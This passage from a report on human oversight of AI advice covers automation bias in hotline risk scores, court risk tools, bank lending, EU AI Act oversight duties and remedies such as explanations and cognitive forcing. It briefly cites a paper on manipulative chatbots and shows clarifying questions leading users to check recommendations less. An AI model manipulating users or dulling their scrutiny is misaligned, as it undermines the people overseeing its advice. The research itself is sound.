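The trials also leave some doubt about whether experienced doctors are better at judging AI advice. They followed wrong advice less, but Sivaraman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which experienced doctors often dismissed AI recommendations regardless of quality. A trial has to report how doctors respond to correct advice as well to show whether they are judging the advice or just tend to reject it.

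### Child-welfare staff and faulty risk scores

The best natural test of whether people override AI advice comes from a child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that gave most calls a score from 1 to 20, estimating the risk that the children would later be removed from their home or reported again. Hotline workers saw the score when they decided whether to have the family investigated. If the risk of removal scored 18 or more, the tool marked the call as a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

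The tool turned out to be miscalculating some of the information behind its scores, often recording a zero where there should have been a higher number. Most scores were still correct or nearly so, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the tool should have displayed and compared it with what workers saw and did. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

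The workers investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, probably because the agency had no capacity for more, but the tool influenced which ones they chose. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers did not always follow the label either. They investigated only 66% of the reports that carried it, even though they had to ask a supervisor before dropping one. When the label was a mistake, they investigated 57%. They also still investigated many reports whose scores were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others.

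Later investigations suggest that they picked out the right families. Of the investigated families in that range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, and for only 15% of the rest. These figures cover only families that someone visited, so they can't show how many children in danger the hotline missed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can help guard against an algorithm's errors. The evidence supports this, but it doesn't show that workers recognised the errors, because someone who ignored the score would also investigate serious reports more often than minor ones. Since nobody recorded what workers thought before they saw the score, we can't tell how often they changed their minds or refused to.

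Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was. If the score made so little difference, it is unclear why investigations of these reports rose by 13 points after the tool arrived. There may have been too few badly underestimated reports to reveal a difference, or the tool may have led workers to study families' histories more closely in general.

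The setting also helped workers judge well. They heard the caller's account and could look up the correct information in the family's records. They had learned the job before the tool existed, and the tool showed them only a number, without reasons that might have persuaded them to stop checking. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired after the tool's introduction would do as well, which matters more as fewer workers remember doing the job without it.

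### Judges who accept some errors more readily than others

De-Arteaga and colleagues also review older research on courts, which is less encouraging. Officials expected pretrial risk scores to reduce the number of defendants held in jail, but the number fell less than they had hoped or not at all, largely because judges differed so much in how closely they followed the scores. In Kentucky, Albright found that the gap in incarceration between Black and white defendants widened after judges began receiving scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, and judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often when the defendant was Black.

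In Maryland, court staff sometimes made mistakes that produced the wrong sentencing recommendation. This created a test much like the one in Allegheny County, but without an AI. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Skill at spotting mistakes can't alone explain this difference, because judges should then have caught both kinds.

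Judges' acceptance therefore depended on who the defendant was and the direction of the error. Similarly, the HR and banking professionals sometimes overrode a fair model in favour of people of their own nationality. In both cases, the power to override the advice let people's own preferences influence the decision again.

### Bank customers who hear that a banker was involved

Many people receive AI advice only after a professional has reviewed it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large German savings bank in autumn 2021 to test how this review affects customers. The AI predicted whether borrowers would default on personal loans and was right 73% of the time.

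The researchers first had 27 of the bank's advisers assess loans, see the AI's estimates of the risk and then reassess them. The advisers moved towards the AI's estimates without giving up their own views, and their final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time. The advisers' recommendations were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

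Customers at two branches then decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, received advice and decided again. At least one in ten customers would be paid according to one of their decisions. The analysis covered 130 customers in three groups. One group received the AI's advice, another received advice from a banker working with the AI, and the third received the banker's advice without learning that an AI was involved.

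On the four loans where the AI and the banker gave the same advice, customers' final decisions matched it 79.2% of the time when a banker was involved and 68.3% when one wasn't. Across all ten loans, a banker's involvement raised agreement by 15.5 percentage points, after adjusting for customers' first decisions and differences in the advice. The effect was stronger for riskier loans.

Customers were not significantly more likely to follow advice from a banker and an AI together than from a banker alone, as they should have been if they thought the two would catch each other's mistakes. Yang and colleagues ran a further experiment online and concluded that a human's involvement mainly made people feel more comfortable with the advice. In terms of the elaboration likelihood model, which Hong and colleagues used to explain reactions to the sexist recruiter, the banker was a peripheral cue.

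Customers were more willing to accept advice with the banker's name on it, even though the banker had not made it more accurate. Seven of the ten recommendations were right from either source, so the customers who followed the advice more did better financially. If most had been wrong, the banker's name would presumably have cost them money.

People may give less weight to formal assurances of quality than to the presence of a person. In the experiment reported in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), people gave an AI adviser no more money to invest when it was certified or mathematically verified than when it was neither. They gave a human adviser significantly more than the AI advisers, though the difference was small (0.27 standard deviations). Customers who rely on a person's presence rather than on evidence of quality depend heavily on that person having done a proper review.

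### What European law expects of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, or stop it.

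These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which according to the National Law Review include employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

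The power to disregard an output is the ability listed in Article 14 that people at work most clearly use. Intensive-care clinicians rejected much of what the AI recommended, and hotline workers dropped a third of the reports they were supposed to investigate. Using that power on the right cases is harder. Judges in Kentucky could also disregard the output, and their overrides widened a racial gap.

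Noticing a malfunction is a different skill from making a good decision despite one. The hotline workers often made sensible decisions when the score was wrong, but they apparently never worked out that the tool had a fault. Each worker saw one report at a time, and a single odd score is easy to dismiss. Someone who compared hundreds of scores with the underlying records would have had a much better chance of finding the fault, so an organisation can't leave detecting malfunctions to the people who handle individual cases.

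On present evidence, awareness of automation bias is the weakest of the law's safeguards. A doctor can know that people trust machines too much and still not notice that a particular mammogram rating is wrong. Gaudeul and colleagues warned some professionals about a discriminatory model, but those professionals still followed it as often as others followed a fair one. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that awareness is difficult to enforce. It also argues that the Act puts too much of the burden on the companies that provide AI systems, and so neglects causes of automation bias in a system's design and in the setting where people use it. For example, the hospital, not the provider, decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour.

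The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people at a distance by their faces. With some exceptions, including certain police and border uses, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Both reviewers start from the system's answer, whereas the tie-breaker that Berger and colleagues propose judges the case without it. The second check adds little if the same misleading resemblance fools both reviewers.

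Companies will look to technical standards to define effective oversight in practice, because a system that meets the official standards counts as complying with the law. Most of these standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and describes the rest as still in development. Article 14 doesn't set a figure for how many of a system's errors an overseer should catch, or require anyone to measure this. The pathologists in the lung trial were free to reject any of the AI's predictions, but they still ended up agreeing with 93 of its 120 mistakes.

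## How to make acceptance more selective

People who are free to reject an AI's advice need a way to tell which advice to reject. Designers have tried explaining the advice, making people think before they see it, paying them for accuracy, and having chatbots ask questions before answering. Most of these methods change how often people follow the AI, but few clearly help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

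### How to tell whether a remedy works

A good remedy raises acceptance of correct advice, lowers acceptance of incorrect advice, or does both. If the two rates rise or fall together by about the same amount, the remedy has only changed people's overall willingness to follow the AI.

More accurate final decisions don't prove that a remedy has made people more selective, because people can become more accurate just by following a good AI more often. A remedy can also make people more selective without improving their accuracy, if they reject more of the wrong advice but also some of the right advice.

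### Explanations

According to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), many researchers expected that explanations would help people spot bad reasons and so notice when an AI was wrong.

Bansal and colleagues tested this idea with more than 1,500 people in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). In earlier experiments where explanations had seemed to help, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, so the explanations might have helped only by persuading people to follow it. This study therefore used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted passages in the review or a short argument for the answer.

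On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. No form of explanation significantly improved on showing the AI's confidence. For beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there.

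The researchers also tried an explanation that presented evidence for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final decisions were not significantly more accurate. Explanations written by a person worked no better, although 53% of participants found them useful, compared with 38% for the AI's own explanations of beer reviews.

Visual explanations have also been disappointing in a hiring task. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024), people checked 16 CVs against the requirements for a job at a car company. The AI's advice was right for three-quarters of the CVs. In two experiments, the AI coloured the words that had mattered most to its judgement, but this did not significantly improve people's decisions, even when they had unlimited time.

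A third experiment, with 320 students, used a simpler display. Each requirement had a bar that was green if the AI rated the applicant as meeting it and red if not. The researchers expected this to expose some mistakes, such as when every bar was green but the AI rated the applicant unsuitable. The bars did not significantly improve decisions either, and they made people more confident when the advice was wrong.

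People mostly judged the CVs for themselves, although Cecil and colleagues describe the harm from wrong advice as over-reliance. In the experiment with bars, people were right 72% of the time without advice, 77% with correct advice and 63% with incorrect advice. By the calculation for experiments without initial answers, they accepted about 17% of the correct advice and 13% of the incorrect advice that could have changed their decisions, so they were hardly selective when they did listen to the AI.

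Explanations can make people more selective when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A marked route through a maze would meet this condition, because anyone can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighting words on a CV doesn't, because the recruiter still has to read the CV to learn whether the AI missed something.

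Links to sources may also make checking easier. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while sources encouraged people to accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones. But citations made physicians accept more of a language model's wrong answers, so a source probably helps only people who open it and can quickly find the relevant passage.

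### Showing more of the AI's working

Some AI systems combine several kinds of data, such as a scan and a patient's history, into one recommendation. People might judge the recommendation better if they could see what the AI concluded from each kind. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 people in Germany and Austria, who judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high.

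All participants saw the car's photographs and specifications along with the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw one verdict based only on the photographs and another based only on the specifications. Half of the participants received written explanations. These combinations made four versions of the interface, each used by 60 people.

| What the AI showed | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Difference | Final decisions right |
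|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8.3 points | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 points | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, all explained | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

From the plainest interface to the richest, acceptance of correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%. But people overrode wrong advice less often, in 35.4% of cases instead of 43.8%. Selectivity therefore hardly changed, at 11.6 points with the plainest interface and 12.8 with the richest. (These rates include cases in which people would have agreed with the AI anyway.)

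A signal detection analysis supports the same conclusion. People's sensitivity (d′) rose only from about 0.30 to 0.38, while their response bias (c) moved further towards acceptance, from about −0.31 to −0.56.

Final decisions still improved by about five percentage points, because the AI was right about 75% of the cars. If the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time, the same changes in acceptance would have made people less accurate with the richest interface than with the plainest one. People would have done better by always following the AI than they did with any of the four interfaces.

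When the two separate verdicts on a car agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference.

Participants had no good reason to find the agreement reassuring. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. The separate verdicts also came from the same model, so they could share its mistakes. In a real system, conflicting verdicts may well be a sign of error. The researchers suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and telling people what the conflict implies about the AI's reliability, but they haven't yet tested this.

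### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think about a decision. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a planned pause may prevent a hasty mistake. With AI, the usual methods are to ask people for their own answer before they see the advice, delay the advice, or show it only on request.

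Buçinca and colleagues compared advice that appeared immediately with all three methods: having participants answer before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to see it. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

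When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people who immediately saw its advice followed it 64% of the time. People in the forcing conditions followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient more often (27% compared with 8%), but people with no AI found it in 49% of the same meals.

Across all meals, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since the AI was right in three-quarters of the meals, this implies that people accepted about 67% of its correct identifications with forcing and 72% without it. The gap between the shares of correct and incorrect advice they accepted was therefore roughly 19 points with forcing, up from 8 without it. This rough calculation from rounded averages suggests that forcing did make people more selective. Accuracy barely changed because correct advice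 was three times as common as incorrect advice, so accepting slightly less of it nearly cancelled the benefit of rejecting much more incorrect advice.

Participants found the versions with forcing more complex. They tended to perform best on cases the AI got wrong when using the designs they liked and trusted least. An organisation that chose the design with the highest satisfaction ratings could therefore end up with the one where people catch the fewest of the AI's errors.

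Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly improved the complete decision (which ingredient to remove and what to replace it with) among participants who said they enjoy effortful thinking, but not among the rest. Yet those who enjoy such thinking trusted and liked the versions with forcing less than the ordinary ones. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva suggests that professionals such as doctors and lawyers may tolerate forcing because the stakes are high, while consumers tend to abandon products that demand effort.

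Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Raees and Papangelis list forcing and second opinions among the remedies that improved reliance, and several types of explanation among those that had no effect, but each entry rests on only a few experiments.

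Cognitive forcing is harder to design for a chatbot that plans and writes a whole document. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people AI-generated plans for five writing tasks and drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before the final review, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both exercises and a fourth did neither.

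People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and the researchers conclude that this exercise reduced over-reliance most effectively. But the difference was significant only in comparison with the "what if" exercise, not with no exercise. Participants still rated the "what if" exercise as more helpful.

A more promising approach is to make people think only when they are likely to know better than the AI. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) had participants predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They used a few of each participant's decisions to build rules that approximated how the participant decided, and let the participant correct them. They then applied the rules to similar past cases to estimate how likely the participant was to be right about a new one.

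In an experiment with 293 people, the researchers used this estimate alongside the AI's likelihood of being right. One version displayed both figures, while others changed how the advice appeared depending on which was higher. All the versions led to more appropriate trust than showing only the AI's confidence, especially when the AI was wrong. The method requires past cases with known answers and some record of each person's judgement, which many workplaces could collect.

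### Paying people to be right

Sometimes the best response to doubtful advice is to admit you don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, that tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to do this. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

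The researchers chose questions that their chatbot almost always got wrong. Newer models often answered most of them correctly, so the experiments show how people respond to bad advice, not how often chatbots give it.

In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, when people weren't rewarded for accuracy, those without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and those with AI answered 9.2% correctly. So people with AI must have given wrong answers to some questions they would otherwise have answered correctly, as well as to some they would have declined. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

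In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining. The table compares participants with and without these stakes. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, so participants couldn't avoid it.

| Experiment | Declined, AI available: no stakes → stakes | Correct, AI available: no stakes → stakes | Declined, no AI: no stakes → stakes |
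|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% | 17% → 21% |
| Third | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% | 32% → 41% |
| Fourth (automatic advice) | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% | 35% → 39% |

When something was at stake, people with AI gave more correct answers, which recovered some of the lost accuracy. When they could choose whether to consult the AI, they also did so less often (on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 in the third experiment). But they still declined to answer far fewer questions than people without AI, and they remained much more confident.

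In the third experiment, people with AI and money at stake got 16% of the questions right, declined 8% and got the other 76% wrong. Over six questions, that works out to an average loss of about 36 cents, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI and nothing for someone who would have declined every question.

These experiments can't show whether stakes made people more selective, because nearly all the advice was wrong. People who consult an AI less will also miss its correct answers. Shaw and Nave's test of money and feedback doesn't show this either, because its participants may have solved more of the puzzles themselves.

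### Questions before the answer

Chatbots increasingly ask clarifying questions before recommending something. The answers can help them give more suitable advice, but the exchange may also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this with 180 people making everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York.

Each participant considered three recommendations. One met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one requirement, for example by scheduling a lock's installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week. Participants could find these errors by comparing the recommendation with a list of requirements beside it. For half of the participants, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed their answers, even in the recommendations with errors.

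People who answered questions accepted 76% of the correct recommendations without changes, while those who received the recommendation directly accepted 61%. They also accepted more of the flawed ones, 52% compared with 39%. The difference between the acceptance rates for correct and flawed recommendations was 24 points with questions and 22 without, so the questions made people more willing to accept recommendations but barely more selective.

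Some of this extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations fitted people's preferences better. But people also spent less time reviewing them, 55 seconds on average instead of 81. They accepted flawed recommendations 60% of the time when the error concerned a part of the decision the chatbot had asked about, and 43% of the time when it concerned another part. Someone who has just told a chatbot that she wants to install the lock herself may see that the recommendation reflects this and not check the delivery date.

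Afterwards, the researchers explained each planted error and asked whether participants had noticed it. Participants had accepted the flawed paragraph 24% of the time when they said they had noticed the specific problem, 90% when they had only suspected that something was wrong, and 92% when they had noticed nothing. A remedy that makes people vaguely suspicious is therefore unlikely to help much unless it also helps them find the problem.

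Questions about the answer may work better than questions about the user. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were better at recognising a chatbot's flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about what it had claimed. A chatbot could ask, for example, "Which of your requirements does this delivery date affect?"

### Why more acceptance isn't necessarily success

Many remedies aim instead to stop people rejecting useful algorithms. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. On average, the remedies reduced it by 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people used the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55. The researchers consider it promising to tell people how many others found the algorithm useful and to describe the task in more objective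 terms.

Neither gives people any information about a particular recommendation. If 10,000 other people liked an algorithm, that is true whether its advice is right or wrong, so we should expect people to accept more good advice and more bad advice. Letting people slightly adjust an algorithm's forecasts has the same limitation.

The benefit of a remedy that raises acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with people. Suppose people and the AI disagree on 100 questions with two possible answers, and people accept 35% of the correct advice and 20% of the incorrect advice. A remedy then raises both rates by 20 percentage points.

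| AI right in | Final answers right before | Final answers right after |
|---|---|---|
| 62 of 100 disagreements | 52 | 57 |
| 38 of 100 disagreements | 63 | 58 |

Selectivity is 15 points throughout, but the remedy adds five correct answers in one case and removes five in the other. Both would look like successes in a study that measured only aversion. Reducing aversion makes sense for an organisation that has established that its algorithm is usually right when staff disagree with it.

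### A procedure for choosing a remedy

An organisation that plans to give its staff an AI adviser could proceed as follows.

1. **Measure both acceptance rates.** Give staff past cases with known outcomes, and have them answer before and after they see the AI's advice. Among the cases where they first disagreed with it, calculate how often they accepted correct and incorrect advice. Compare their final accuracy with what they would have achieved by always following the AI and by never following it.

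2. **Find out which error costs more.** Multiply the number of each kind of error by what one such error costs. If accepting a wrong recommendation does three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, staff should accept a recommendation only when they think it is at least 75% likely to be right.

3. **Choose a remedy for the problem you found.** If staff reject too much good advice from an accurate system, show them its record. If they accept too much of everything, ask for their own answer first, at least in the cases they tend to judge well. If they can't tell good advice from bad, give them something they can check quickly, such as the exact passage behind a claim or a list of requirements beside the recommendation. If that fails too, have a second person settle disagreements without seeing the advice, or use whichever of the AI and the staff is right more often. Let people answer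 "I don't know" and pass the case on.

4. **Measure again with planted errors.** Randomly assign staff to work with or without the remedy on past cases, never on live ones, and include correct advice as well as errors. Plant mistakes that the real system could make and that a careful person could find. In a pilot study by Zheng and colleagues, six of 21 people identified a broken requirement but only one identified a factual error, which would have left too few detections to compare. Detecting a fall from 50% to 35% in acceptance of wrong advice takes roughly 170 wrong recommendations in each group, and more if each person judges many of them. Keep the remedy if it lowers the total cost of errors, and repeat the test whenever the AI or the kind of cases changes.
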